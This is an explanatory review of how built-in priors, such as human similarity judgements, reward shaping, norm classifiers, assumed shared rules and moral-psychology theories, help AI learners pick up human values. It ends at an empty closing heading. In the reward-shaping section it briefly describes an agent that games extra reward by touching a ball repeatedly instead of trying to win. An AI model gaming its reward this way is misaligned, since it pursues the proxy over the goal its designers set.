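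Researchers disagree about whether large models still need built-in symmetry, since more data and capacity might let them learn it. *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks* (2025) compared versions of one architecture and found that those with stronger built-in symmetry were more data-efficient.

### A human prior on two kinds of puzzle

Researchers can also vary how well a prior fits a task by keeping the prior the same and changing the task. In *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) did this with puzzles on a four-by-four board. An agent has to uncover all the red tiles and as few white ones as possible, so guessing the pattern early helps.

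People made the first set of boards in a chain. Each person saw a board with one tile covered, guessed the tile's colour assuming that a very simple rule had produced the board, and passed the result to the next person. A neural network trained on these boards then produced a second set by filling in tiles in the same way. The two sets had similar statistics, such as the number of red tiles, but only the human set came directly from people's sense of what makes a simple pattern.

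All the agents trained on human-made boards. An ordinary agent nevertheless did better on the machine-made ones, unlike people, who did better on the human-made ones. Kumar and colleagues had some agents also predict a numerical encoding of how people had described each board, for instance as a U shape. This improved the agents' performance on the human-made boards and worsened it on the machine-made ones, though the evidence for the harm (p = 0.021) was weaker than the evidence for the gain (p < 0.0001).

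Descriptions that only listed the positions of the red tiles improved performance on both sets. So the extra task helped in itself, but the human abstractions made the benefit depend on the task set. On this evidence, a human prior is useful when the task reflects human habits of thought, as predicting people's moral judgements should.

### Similarity judgements as a prior for values

*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) tested whether a learner picks up values faster if it shares people's sense of similarity. For example, if a household robot takes a child's sweets and its owner objects, the robot should stop taking sweets and also avoid similar actions that nobody has yet objected to. Which actions it avoids depends on which ones it treats as similar.

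The learners use a kernel, a table of how similar each pair of actions is. A learner predicts the rating of a new action from the ratings of actions it has tried, giving more weight to similar ones. The kernel stays fixed as the learner receives ratings. Representational alignment is the rank correlation between the learner's similarities and those people assign to the same pairs. It equals 1 when both rank all the pairs in the same order of similarity.

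Wynn and colleagues derive the effect of a wrong kernel from a small case. The learner has ratings y₁ and y₂ for two actions and must predict a third. Let c be the similarity of the two rated actions to each other, and let s be the similarity of the new action to each of them. If every action has a similarity of 1 to itself, then

predicted rating = s(y₁ + y₂) / (1 + c).

Suppose taking sweets has a rating of −1, taking a wallet has a rating of −2, and the new action is taking a bicycle. If people's similarities are s = 0.6 and c = 0.5, the prediction is −1.2. A learner that sets s to 0.3 instead predicts −0.6, an error of 0.6. A learner that has s right but sets c to 0.2, an equally large mistake, predicts −1.5, an error of only 0.3.

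The same pattern holds in their derivation for larger numbers of actions, provided the similarities are uniform. The error grows in proportion to mistakes about how new actions relate to old ones, and more slowly with mistakes about how the old actions relate to each other. A learner therefore most needs to agree with people about how unfamiliar cases resemble familiar ones.

"Error" here means the distance from what a learner that used people's similarity judgements would predict. The derivation doesn't show that this prediction is correct. If those judgements have little to do with the value in question, a learner could match them perfectly and still predict badly.

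### Where a representation starts to do harm

Wynn and colleagues first simulated 50 actions with random morality scores between −3 and 3. At each step, the learner used Thompson sampling to choose from ten of them and received a noisy version of the chosen action's score. A run ended when the learner picked the best available action five times in a row.

The ideal kernel gave two actions a similarity of 6 minus the difference between their scores. To reduce the alignment, the researchers replaced the scores of some actions with random ones before computing the similarities. The number of scores replaced ranged from none to all 50, across more than 2,300 runs with three kinds of learner. Alignment's correlation with average reward was between 0.65 and 0.75, depending on the kind of learner, and its correlation with the number of immoral actions was between −0.70 and −0.80.

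The ideal kernel is an extremely strong prior because it comes from the scores the learner has to discover. If the ratings had no noise, two different ones would be enough to work out all 50 scores. People's similarity judgements contain much less information about morality than this kernel does.

At low alignment, the learners did worse than ordinary Thompson sampling, which has no representation of similarity and so treats each action separately. In the plots of performance against alignment, a dotted red line marks the result without a representation, and the crossover is where a learner's curve meets this line. The similarities save the learner from trying every action when alignment is above the crossover, but below it they spread each rating to actions that don't deserve it. Wynn and colleagues report the crossover for all three kinds of learner but don't give the level of alignment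 at which it occurs.

The position of the crossover also depends on how good the comparison learner is, and this one received less informative feedback. The learners with a kernel received numerical scores. According to the appendix, Wynn and colleagues gave the learner without one only successes and failures, with a higher chance of success for more moral actions. An action with a score of 3 succeeds about 95% of the time, and one with a score of 2 about 88%. Telling these two apart takes roughly 16 times as many successes and failures as numerical scores. Equal feedback would probably put the crossover at a higher level of alignment, so more of the imperfect kernels would count as harmful.

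### Fifty actions and ten values

For the experiments with human data, Wynn and colleagues wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as refusing to pay a taxi driver or wearing a scary costume to a costume party. Two hundred people judged how similar the actions were. Another 200 each rated the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten values, with 20 people per value: morality, fairness, honesty, integrity, loyalty, compassion, enjoyability, difficulty, effect on social status, and effect on popularity.

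The kernels came from 20 language models, whose alignment with people's similarity judgements ranged from 0.06 to 0.40. Each learner had 1,000 steps to learn about 25 of the actions, then chose among the other 25 without further learning. The researchers repeated this 100 times for each model.

For morality, the correlation between alignment and average reward was 0.36 during learning and 0.63 on the held-out actions. The held-out correlation was 0.77 when alignment was measured only on the similarities between old and held-out actions, and 0.50 when it was measured only on those among the old actions. The theory predicts this order, and it held for nine of the ten values.

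These correlations alone don't show that alignment caused the improvement, since a model with more human-like similarities may be better in other ways. Wynn and colleagues therefore moved the models' kernels step by step towards the human one, and performance improved for every model. In an earlier version of the study, alignment and reward had a correlation of 0.89 across corrupted versions of the human kernel, but only 0.24 across real language models. Kernels built from GPT-3.5's judgements did well in that version despite an alignment of just 0.15. Alignment matters when everything else stays the same, but it was a poor guide for choosing among the models that existed then.

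The effect on safety during learning was mixed. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, learners with better-aligned kernels took slightly more actions rated below 50. Wynn and colleagues found that most of these extra actions were rated only just below 50, and that the same learners took far fewer actions rated near zero, a difference in severity that would not show up in a count of violations.

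Better alignment helped learners with nine of the ten values, but it did not help them find the more difficult of the held-out actions. The appendix gives a correlation of −0.24 between alignment and reward for difficulty, which the paper describes as not significant. Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty depends too much on each person's own abilities for a shared representation to capture it. By the same reasoning, a prior based on average opinion should help least with values on which people differ most. The study's raters were English-speaking internet users in the United States, and the analysis used only their average ratings.

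### A reward for the length of the text

Wynn and colleagues also ran a control in which the reward was the number of characters in an action's description. Description length is unrelated to values, so the human kernel should lose its advantage. They compared the human kernel with one that treats descriptions of similar length as similar. The table gives average rewards on a scale from 0 to 100.

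| Source of similarities | What the reward measures | While learning | On held-out actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Morality | 80.0 | 71.3 |
| Text length | Morality | 44.1 | 51.6 |
| People | Text length | 70.2 | 48.3 |
| Text length | Text length | 80.4 | 44.3 |

While learning, each kernel did best on its own task. On the morality task, the length kernel took 594 immoral actions in 1,000 steps, compared with 38 for the human kernel. But on the held-out actions, the human kernel did slightly better even when the reward was text length. Wynn and colleagues attribute this to a few unlucky divisions of the actions into learned and held-out sets. The control therefore supports the idea that a kernel must suit its task during learning, but it doesn't clearly support the same idea for generalisation.

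The first column also shows that the two kernels failed to different degrees on tasks they didn't suit. With the human kernel, the learner still reached 70.2 on text length. It had 1,000 steps and 25 actions, so it could try each action 40 times on average, which was enough to make up for much of the poor fit. With the length kernel, the learner did not recover like this on morality. One reason may be that two descriptions of equal length have the same similarity to everything, so a learner that relies on this kernel can never give them different ratings, however much data it sees.

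### Frozen kernels and current language models

Unlike these learners, a language model can change its representation during training. Its initial measure of similarity is therefore closer to a soft constraint than to a frozen kernel, and if that measure is bad, enough training might correct it. Short descriptions also leave out much of what makes real moral cases hard, such as what the people involved knew.

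Wynn and colleagues gave nine language models a text version of the same task and had them choose the actions themselves. The task was too easy for them. Most took fewer than one immoral action on average, and the worst took about three. The correlation between representational alignment and reward was still positive, but only 0.1. These models had already learned a lot about human morality, so the experiment gives little evidence about how they would learn a new value.

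In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied that kind of learning in four open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They trained each model on one value at a time, using 49 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. They then measured how the training changed the model's behaviour on 66 values, in situations where two values conflict. For example, training a model to be honest might also make it more or less considerate.

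They tried to predict these side effects from how similar the values were. Similarity between written descriptions of the values was almost useless, with a correlation of 0.05. The embedding model used to measure it also supplied one of the 20 kernels in the study by Wynn and colleagues. Examples of behaviour worked substantially better than descriptions, even with the same embedding model. The best methods used the models' internal activity as they processed responses for and against each value. These methods reached a correlation of 0.45, compared with a maximum of about 0.89 for any such measure.

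Similarity therefore still helps predict how values generalise in newer models, but the useful similarities are in how a model processes behaviour, and short descriptions of the values don't reveal them. The experiment doesn't show whether human-like similarities would help, because Liu and colleagues compared the models' representations with the effects of training, not with people's judgements. They also didn't look for a level of similarity below which a representation does harm.

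They did find that some combinations of values were more robust than others. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 64 sets of six values, then inserted into the conversation a reply that went against those values. Models trained on values with similar internal representations were more likely to return to them afterwards (correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the written descriptions of the values was not significantly related to robustness.

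Current models also seem to start with a prior that fits some people better than others. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) adapted models to individual users and found that the models took on prosocial values more readily than self-enhancement values. Adaptation significantly improved the fit for users with self-enhancement values too, but the models were still less well aligned with some values than with others.

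## Reinforcement learning agents given social norms in advance

Wynn and colleagues' learners started with information about which actions are similar, and learned from ratings which ones people approve of. A designer can also give a reinforcement learning agent the norm itself before it practises a task. The designer can give the agent extra reward for following the norm, or bias its choices towards approved actions. In an environment with other agents, the agent may instead start with the assumption that the others follow shared rules, and infer those rules from their behaviour.

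### Extra reward as a hint or as a goal

Reward shaping, which means adding reward to guide an agent, can backfire. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a football-playing agent that earns extra reward for touching the ball. The agent might learn to touch the ball repeatedly instead of trying to win.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this problem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and the agent receives

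γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′. The discount factor γ is the present value of one point of reward received a step later.

Suppose a delivery robot has γ = 0.9, and its designer gives a flowerbed a potential of −10 and everywhere else a potential of 0. The robot loses 9 points when it steps into the flowerbed and gains 10 when it steps out one step later. Discounted to the time it stepped in, those 10 points are worth 9, so the loss and gain cancel. If the shortest route crosses the flowerbed, it is therefore still the best route. A fixed penalty of 10 points per crossing would instead make the robot go round the flowerbed, unless the shortcut saved it more than 10 points.

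Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling the original, can alter the best policy in some environments. So a designer who wants a norm to change the agent's final behaviour can't express it as a potential. Sterkenburg's distinction for fairness requirements applies here too. A norm expressed as a potential serves as a hint about where reward lies, whereas a plain penalty makes it part of the goal.

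The hint works like the starting guess in the white-lie example. Many agents keep a running estimate, or Q-value, of the future reward from each action in each state. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) proved that adding the potential to the starting estimates has the same effect as giving the agent the shaping reward. Given the same experiences, agents trained either way make identical updates and, under almost all common methods of choosing actions, have the same chance of taking each action next.

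A hint can also slow learning. Wiewiora points out that an agent whose estimates start too low may take exponentially long to find its goal for the first time. The robot could face this problem if its only route to the customer ran through the flowerbed.

Even a perfect potential doesn't ensure fast learning. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used the true value of each state as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid. The best action in each state then has a shaped value of zero, and worse actions have negative values. An agent whose estimates all start at zero keeps trying untried actions, because they look as good as the best one. Starting the estimates slightly below zero solved this.

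Gupta, Zhai and Pacchiano (2022) proved in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* that particular shaped rewards reduce the number of samples needed, using a method that also encourages exploration. But the classical guarantee about the final policy requires a fixed potential. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that many current systems revise their guidance during training, and that nobody has settled how fast it can change without destabilising the learner.

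### Ethics shaping

*A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wu and Lin, 2018) uses an extra reward that can change the final policy because it isn't based on a potential. Wu and Lin assume that most human behaviour is ethical, whatever people are doing. A shopping robot could therefore learn from records of people walking about that it should help a lost child, even if none of those people were shopping.

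The method estimates a human policy from the records and compares it with the agent's. The agent receives a penalty for taking an action that people almost never take if it is more likely than they are to take it. It receives a bonus for taking an action that people usually take if it is less likely than they are to take it. The size of the penalty or bonus grows with the KL divergence between the two policies in that state.

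Wu and Lin compared agents with and without this reward on three tasks.

| Task | Norm in the human data | Effect on conduct | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch milk in few steps | Comfort crying babies, don't step on quiet ones | More babies comforted, fewer stepped on | Learning speed about the same |
| Drive without collisions | Avoid injured cats | Fewer cats hit | No significant difference |
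| Drive without collisions | Pick up confused elderly people | More people rescued | Slightly lower reward, similar collisions |

The milk task used a 10-by-10 grid with 16 babies, five of them crying. There are 48,620 shortest routes to the milk, so the agent had many ways to be considerate without travelling much further. It comforted more babies than the simulated people did because it planned ahead, while they reacted only to babies next to them. The extra reward also reduced violations during training, which matters for an agent that trains in the real world.

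However, a program generated the "human" data. In the milk task, for instance, simulated people wandered at random and followed the norms 95% of the time. The experiments therefore show that an agent can learn a norm that researchers have put into the data, but not that records of real behaviour contain norms clearly enough to learn from. The method also treats rare actions as wrong and common ones as right, so it would penalise a harmless but unusual action and reward a widespread bad habit. Wu and Lin ask for data from people with many different aims, which should help with unusual actions but not with bad habits that most people share.

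### A classifier trained on a children's comic

Norms can also come from stories written to teach them. *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip that has appeared in an American children's magazine since 1940, shows Gallant behaving properly and Goofus behaving badly in the same everyday situations. For *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019), Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, replaced the two names with pronouns, and trained models on half the sentences to tell good conduct from bad.

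They then tested the models on the other half and on two new sources: plot ideas from a 1928 writers' handbook and science fiction plot summaries. They kept only the plot ideas on which at least four of five raters agreed and the science fiction sentences on which all five did. The table gives the accuracy of BERT, a language model from 2018. The second column gives the score for always choosing the more common label, calculated from the precision and recall in the paper.

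| Test sentences | Always the common label | BERT without the comics | BERT trained on the comics | With further training on the new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comics | 51% | 61.4% | 90.8% | – |
| Plot handbook | 74% | 52.9% | 74.1% | 83.8% |
| Science fiction | 63% | 43.0% | 65.0% | 87.4% |

On the comics, BERT did better than a group of 20 people, who scored 81.8%. On the new sources, it was barely more accurate than always giving the same answer until it was trained on labelled examples from them. Some of what it learned from the comics still carried over, since its answers on the new sources correlated with the raters' (0.34 and 0.38, compared with 0.82 on the comics). XLNet, a similar model, reached 73.1% on science fiction but only 54.3% on the plot handbook.

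The last column doesn't show that the comics saved data. To show that, Frazier and colleagues would have needed to train a model on the new source alone and count how many labels it took to reach the same accuracy.

### Steering agents with the classifier

Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, used the comic-trained classifier to guide agents in three text-based games. They did not train it further on the games. (They credit it with 83% and 85% accuracy on new sources without extra training, but the 2019 paper reports accuracies that high only after extra training.)

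For some agents, the method multiplied the task reward by the classifier's rating of the action. For another agent, it multiplied the network's score for each available action by the classifier's rating before the agent chose. That agent still learned from the original reward, but such a bias changes an agent's conduct for as long as it stays in place. The baseline was an agent with no classifier.

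In *Superhero World*, an agent must stop a bank robbery, and the violent route is shorter than the peaceful one. The ordinary agent learned to prefer violence. The agents with a modified reward almost always took the peaceful route, and the agent with biased choices took it more than half the time.

In *Clerk World*, a post office worker earns reward for stamping forms and gives up the chance to earn some of it by helping a customer or colleague. The ordinary agent and the agents with a modified reward learned not to help, possibly because helping earns no task reward, so multiplying that reward by a good rating still gives zero. The agent with biased choices helped much more often, but earned only about 40% of the highest task score.

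In *Playground World*, all the agents earned the full task reward while getting ready for a team game. For two of the agents with the classifier, about 40% of the counted actions were "normative". The paper defines a normative action as any action that the shortest solution doesn't need and that doesn't make the task fail, which, taken literally, includes annoying a teammate.

The classifier's ratings suggest that what it learned from the comic transferred badly. On average, it rated shooting the robbers, making fun of others and annoying teammates as more normative than not, but walking north, south, east and west as more non-normative than not. The clerk in *Clerk World* has to walk around to find the forms, so some of the lost reward may come from a bias against walking rather than from helping. Al Nahian and colleagues attribute the loss to helping, but they note that a later fall in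 reward did not coincide with more normative actions.

The wording of the action descriptions also affected behaviour. Crowd workers had written three descriptions of each action for the classifier to rate. In *Superhero World*, one kind of agent strongly preferred the peaceful route with two sets of descriptions but mixed peaceful and violent actions with the third, though the game was otherwise unchanged. The experiments measured conduct and task reward, but did not test whether the classifier reduced the amount of practice an agent needed.

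### Assuming that others share the rules

An agent can also start without any particular norm and assume only that the agents around it share some. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) tested this in a simulated world where agents gather apples near a river that gets dirty unless someone cleans it. A newcomer watches three experienced agents who follow five rules, such as not taking apples from another agent's land. The newcomer knows a list of 68 possible rules, but not which ones the others follow.

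When an agent appears to give up a reward, the newcomer treats this as evidence of a rule. Suppose an agent walking past an apple on someone else's land would leave it 20% of the time if there were no rule against taking it, and 90% of the time if there were. Each apple left alone then multiplies the odds of a rule by 4.5. Four sightings raise the probability of a rule from 5% to above 95%, the level at which the experiment counts a rule as learned. The newcomer assumes that everyone follows the same rules, so the four sightings can come from different agents. If it learned each agent's rules separately, it would need four sightings of each agent.

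The newcomer learned most of the five rules within 300 steps. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast this with the millions of steps that earlier agents needed to learn norms from punishment. The comparison favours the newcomer, which also had a list of candidate rules, an accurate model of the world and a model of how others plan. They did not run the same agent without the assumption of shared rules, so the experiment doesn't show how much data the assumption saves on its own.

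The newcomer also learned many rules that didn't exist. After 300 steps it had found 83% of the real rules, but only 32% of the rules it believed in were real, or roughly four real rules and nine false ones. That share had been 47% after 75 steps, so more watching made the problem worse. For example, the newcomer concluded that moving was forbidden when the river was more than 55% dirty. Nobody moved then, but only because regular cleaning kept the river from getting that dirty. The newcomer also tended to adopt overlapping versions of one rule, because it judged each candidate separately.

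The newcomer made the opposite mistake with a rule that was hard to follow. Farmers had to pay the cleaner in apples, which meant chasing the cleaner across the map, and they often failed. The newcomer took these failures as evidence against the rule and gave it an average probability of only 0.4.

In another experiment, new agents repeatedly replaced old ones. A prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but duties such as cleaning the river died out even when agents lived for 600. Each duty applied to only one role, so a new agent had few others to learn it from. Every ten steps, agents also reconsidered which rules to follow, and they often abandoned a duty before finishing it.

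Agents that assume they share rules can come to share them. Three agents that started with no rules tried out possible ones, took each other's behaviour as evidence and came to agree on a set. Many of these rules served no purpose. A useless rule can persist because the agents were built to prefer following any rule they believed in.

### A useful taboo and a harmless one

A pointless rule may still help a group learn. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) studied groups of eight agents, drawn from populations of 12, that gather berries worth 4 points each. One colour of berry is poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats one, the berries it eats are worth only 1 point. By then it has eaten many other berries, so it can't easily tell which one caused the drop.

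A taboo on a poisonous berry means that an agent can be punished for eating it before the poison takes effect. When an agent eats a forbidden berry, the other agents see it change colour. If one of them punishes it, the offender loses 35 points and the punisher gains a net 15, but an agent that punishes an innocent one loses 20. The agents have to learn all of this by trial and error. The researchers compared populations with no taboo, with a taboo on only the poisonous berry, and with taboos on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one.

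Agents never learned to avoid the poison without a taboo. They learned to avoid it with one taboo, and learned faster with two. Groups with the harmless taboo also earned more reward in the middle of training. This difference was significant in three of ten periods, and in two after correction for multiple comparisons.

Köster and colleagues explain this by arguing that chasing and punishing an offender takes the same skill whichever rule the offender broke, while obeying a taboo requires learning to recognise a particular berry. A second taboo produces more offences early on, so agents get more practice at punishing. Punishment then becomes quicker and more certain, which makes it easier to learn which berries to avoid.

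When the researchers put each agent alone in a room with an offender, agents trained with two taboos punished it more readily. Among the 15 populations trained with one taboo, those that punished more at first also spent less time poisoned later (correlation −0.79). The correlation was weaker with two taboos (−0.39) and not significant. A more direct test would give agents trained with one taboo the same amount of extra practice.

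The second taboo is false as a claim about health, but it helped agents learn the true one. Following it also meant giving up a good food, and each punishment lowered the group's total score by 20 points, which may be why the gain in reward was temporary. In an earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), the gain tended to be larger when the poison was harder to identify, though not consistently. A harmless extra rule is therefore most likely to be worthwhile when the useful rule is hard to learn and the group is still bad at enforcing it.

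### Conflicting norms and small worlds

Two norms that are each reasonable can leave an agent with no acceptable action. *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) describes an Isaac Asimov story in which a robot stands still because moving either way risks breaking one of its laws, and its inaction endangers its human colleagues. The paper adds that experimenters have seen similar deadlocks in real robots. Ranking the norms prevents this, but people disagree about how to rank them.

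In the simulated worlds, researchers supplied the ranking themselves. Wu and Lin's simulated drivers put sparing an injured cat ahead of avoiding other cars, an order few people would want in a real car. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents carry out duties in the order they arise, so they could clean a river before doing something more urgent. Neither study tested what happens when the ranking is wrong.

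An agent also has fewer ways to go wrong in a small world. The games allow few actions, so an agent can't invent a harmful one that the norm's author never considered. The berry world marks every offence without error, while people often disagree about whether someone has broken a rule. Because all five real rules were on the newcomer's list of 68, the experiment did not test how it would cope with a society whose rules were missing from the list. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that a language model could supply the starting probabilities for possible norms. The agent would then depend on how accurately that model predicts what people approve of.

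## Models of human moral judgement on small and large datasets

Some researchers predict people's moral judgements with models based on theories from moral psychology, which limit how the features of a case can combine into a verdict. Others train neural networks that can fit almost any pattern. The bias–variance trade-off implies that a model based on a nearly correct theory should predict better on small datasets, and a neural network on large ones. Laboratory studies usually have tens or hundreds of participants, too few to show where the neural network starts to predict better.

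### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is a website, built by researchers at MIT, that asks visitors what a driverless car should do when its brakes fail. The car can stay on course or swerve, and someone dies either way. A typical session has 13 dilemmas. The site uses twenty kinds of character, including a boy, an old woman, a doctor, a criminal and a cat. In some dilemmas, pedestrians are crossing illegally. The site collected about 40 million decisions from people in more than 200 countries.

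### Borrowing information from a group

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, tried to learn one person's values from a handful of these decisions. They drew on a theory from the previous year. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, had proposed that people acquire abstract moral principles, such as how much weight to give to kin, by observing others. The 2018 model has four levels:

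1. **Features.** A table of ones and zeros translates the characters and circumstances of each outcome into 18 abstract features, such as being old, female or a doctor. Three old people score 3 on "old".
2. **Choices.** A person gives each feature a weight, and the value of an outcome is the weighted sum of its features. The probability of swerving is 1/(1 + e^(−U)), where U is the value of swerving minus the value of staying. This is Boltzmann rationality with β = 1.
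3. **Individuals.** Each person's weights come from a normal distribution centred on the group's average weights, or group norm. The distribution also describes how much members differ and which weights go together. Someone who gives infants a high weight, for instance, probably gives pregnant women one too.
4. **The group.** The group norm has its own prior, centred on zero.

The group norm works like the guess in the white-lie example, except that the model learns both the guess and its weight from other people's answers. Suppose a person's judgements scatter around their own view with variance 1, and people's views scatter around the norm with variance 0.25. The norm then counts as 1/0.25 = 4 judgements, so after eight judgements from one person it supplies a third of the estimate. By the earlier formula, using the norm lowers the expected error for anyone whose view is within 0.79 of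 it. The average error also falls, but the error rises for about one person in nine, those with the most unusual values.

Kim and colleagues drew samples of 4 to 128 people from 10,000 visitors to the site. They trained the model on each person's first eight decisions (32 to 1,024 decisions in total) and used it to predict the other five. They compared it with three simpler models.

| Model | Describes cases by | Weights | Effect of adding people |
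|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | Individual characters | One set for everyone | Accuracy rises |
| Benchmark 2 | Abstract features | One set for everyone | Accuracy rises |
| Benchmark 3 | Abstract features | A separate set per person, learned alone | No improvement |
| Hierarchical model | Abstract features | A separate set per person, informed by the group | Accuracy rises steadily |

The paper plots the accuracies without giving the numbers, but it reports that the abstract features, the personal weights and the group each improved accuracy. Benchmark 3 shows why the group matters. Eight either-or answers are too few to determine 18 weights, and without a group the model can't use other people's answers. The group was a random sample of visitors, so the gain from using it did not require a shared culture.

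The model also predicted response times, which it was not trained on. In 22,451 decisions by Americans, people took longer over dilemmas for which the model put the probability of swerving near 50%. But all three benchmarks add up weights in the same way as the full model, so the experiment supports learning from a group but does not compare moral theory with a flexible alternative.

In *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, Sivill (2019) applied the model to data from a driving simulator, where about 200 people each made 24 choices between obstacles such as a boy and an old man. Sivill found that the model's priors were too narrow, and that accuracy improved after relaxing the assumption that people cluster tightly around the norm.

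The most accurate version also used people's stated beliefs. Participants had rated general claims, such as that protecting oneself should come before protecting others, and Sivill centred each person's prior halfway between those ratings and the group norm. This version reached 85.5% accuracy, compared with the 82% Sivill reports for the model overall. Its accuracy varied a good deal between splits of the data, perhaps because some people act on their stated principles more than others do.

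### Where the flexible model overtakes

*Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) compared theory-based models with a flexible model on about 12.5 million Moral Machine decisions in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. The theory-based models, called choice models, add up a value for each side and favour the side with the higher total. The fullest of them gives each character a weight and adds two moral principles, which penalise a side that the car must swerve to save and a side that is crossing illegally. The flexible model was a small neural network that received the same facts about each dilemma.

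In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), the same researchers repeated the comparison with 15.2 million decisions, this time testing on dilemmas absent from the training data. The table gives the models' accuracy in both studies after training on 80% of the data.

| Model | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Every character counts equally | 57.1% | – |
| One weight for humans, one for animals | 63.0% | – |
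| The two principles alone | – | 63.0% |
| A weight for each character | 73.2% | 71.9% |
| Character weights and the two principles | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| The same, with six further principles | 77.1% | 76.0% |
| After three more rounds of additions | – | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 77.4% | 76.8% |

The choice models already predicted well on datasets the size of a large laboratory experiment, and more data barely changed their accuracy. The network was less accurate at first but kept improving with more data. In the first study, its accuracy levelled off above that of the choice models once it had more than about 100,000 decisions. That is roughly 7,700 full sessions on the website, or about a hundred times the largest training set that Kim and colleagues used.

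Even then, the network was only about one percentage point more accurate than the choice model with two principles, though it had more than 3,000 adjustable weights and the choice model had 22. Neither could have come close to 100% accuracy, because people disagree. Predicting the majority's actual choice in every dilemma would match only 80.4% of individual decisions.

The amount of data a network needs to overtake a theory-based model depends on how good the theory is. A model built on the belief that every character counts equally is right 57.1% of the time, and a network would presumably have overtaken it with much less data.

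### Using the gap to improve the theory

The small gap in accuracy came from large errors on particular dilemmas. In one, a baby in a pushchair is crossing illegally in front of the car, and a cat is crossing legally on the other side. About 83% of people saved the baby. The network predicted 80%, but the choice model predicted 43%, because its combined penalties for swerving and illegal crossing outweighed the difference in value between a baby and a cat. People seemed to follow a further principle, that humans come before animals whatever the circumstances.

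Agrawal and colleagues added this principle and five others, which apply when the two sides differ mainly in age, sex, fitness, status or number. They also gave the network all six principles as extra inputs, which improved its predictions on smaller datasets but made no difference on large ones. The network could therefore learn the principles itself given enough data, and supplying them reduced the data it needed. This comparison uses the same network with and without the principles, so it is more direct evidence of a saving than the comparison with choice models.

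They looked for missing principles by comparing the choice model with the network rather than with the raw data, because the largest disagreements with the data were often noise. In one dilemma, for example, 99.4% of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans and spare a dog and three cats, while between 11% and 26% did so in 44 similar dilemmas. The expected squared difference between a choice model and the data equals the model's true error plus the variance of the noise. Comparing the model with a network replaces the noise with the network's errors, which are smaller once the dataset is large enough.

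An automatic search did not find the same principles. It started with 1,562 features, including all combinations of two or three basic facts, and never exceeded 75.9%. The six principles are at least as complex as combinations of twenty facts, so a person had to recognise them. The final choice model matched the network, but it had about 200 weights and was no longer a very simple theory.

### Training a network on a theory first

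A designer with a good theory and little data can also use the theory to give a network its starting point. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, did this for choices between gambles. These are not moral choices, but psychologists have a successful theory of them called BEAST, which combines each gamble's expected value with tendencies such as avoiding immediate regret. The method has three steps:

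1. Generate about 100,000 gambling problems and use BEAST to predict what share of people would choose each option.
2. Train a network to reproduce these predictions.
3. Continue training the network on real human choices, in very small steps so that it doesn't lose what it learned from the theory.

Bourgin and colleagues tested the method on nearly 243,000 human choices across 13,006 problems and kept a fifth of the problems for testing. The table gives the mean squared error in the predicted share of people choosing an option.

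| Problems used for training | Network without the theory | Network trained on the theory first |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 (1%) | 0.039 | 0.016 |
| About 420 (4%) | 0.020 | 0.0138 |
| About 10,400 (all) | 0.00947 | 0.00945 |

With 100 problems, the theory reduced the typical error from about 20 percentage points to 13. Trained on 420, the pretrained network slightly outperformed a random forest (a method that averages many decision trees) trained on all 10,400. With all the data, the theory gave almost no benefit, as one would expect of a soft constraint, and it did no lasting harm.

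The benefit depends on the theory. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports an open competition to predict choices between gambles, with 210 training problems. Of 20 entries, the only one that used no psychological theory came 16th. The winning entry, by Bourgin's team, used BEAST's predictions and components as inputs to a learning algorithm. A model based on BEAST without machine learning came second and was not significantly worse.

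Plonsky and colleagues also tried other theories as inputs. They scored each model by the number of people one would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model did. On problems without feedback, the model built on BEAST scored 16.8. The model using the best version of prospect theory, the best-known account of how people weigh gains and losses, scored 7.6, and the one using the priority heuristic, a rule of thumb, scored 3.7.

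Supplying a theory's predictions as an input also protects against some errors in the theory, because the algorithm learns how those predictions relate to real choices. Plonsky and colleagues point out that for algorithms based on decision trees, exactly reversed predictions would be just as useful as the originals.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

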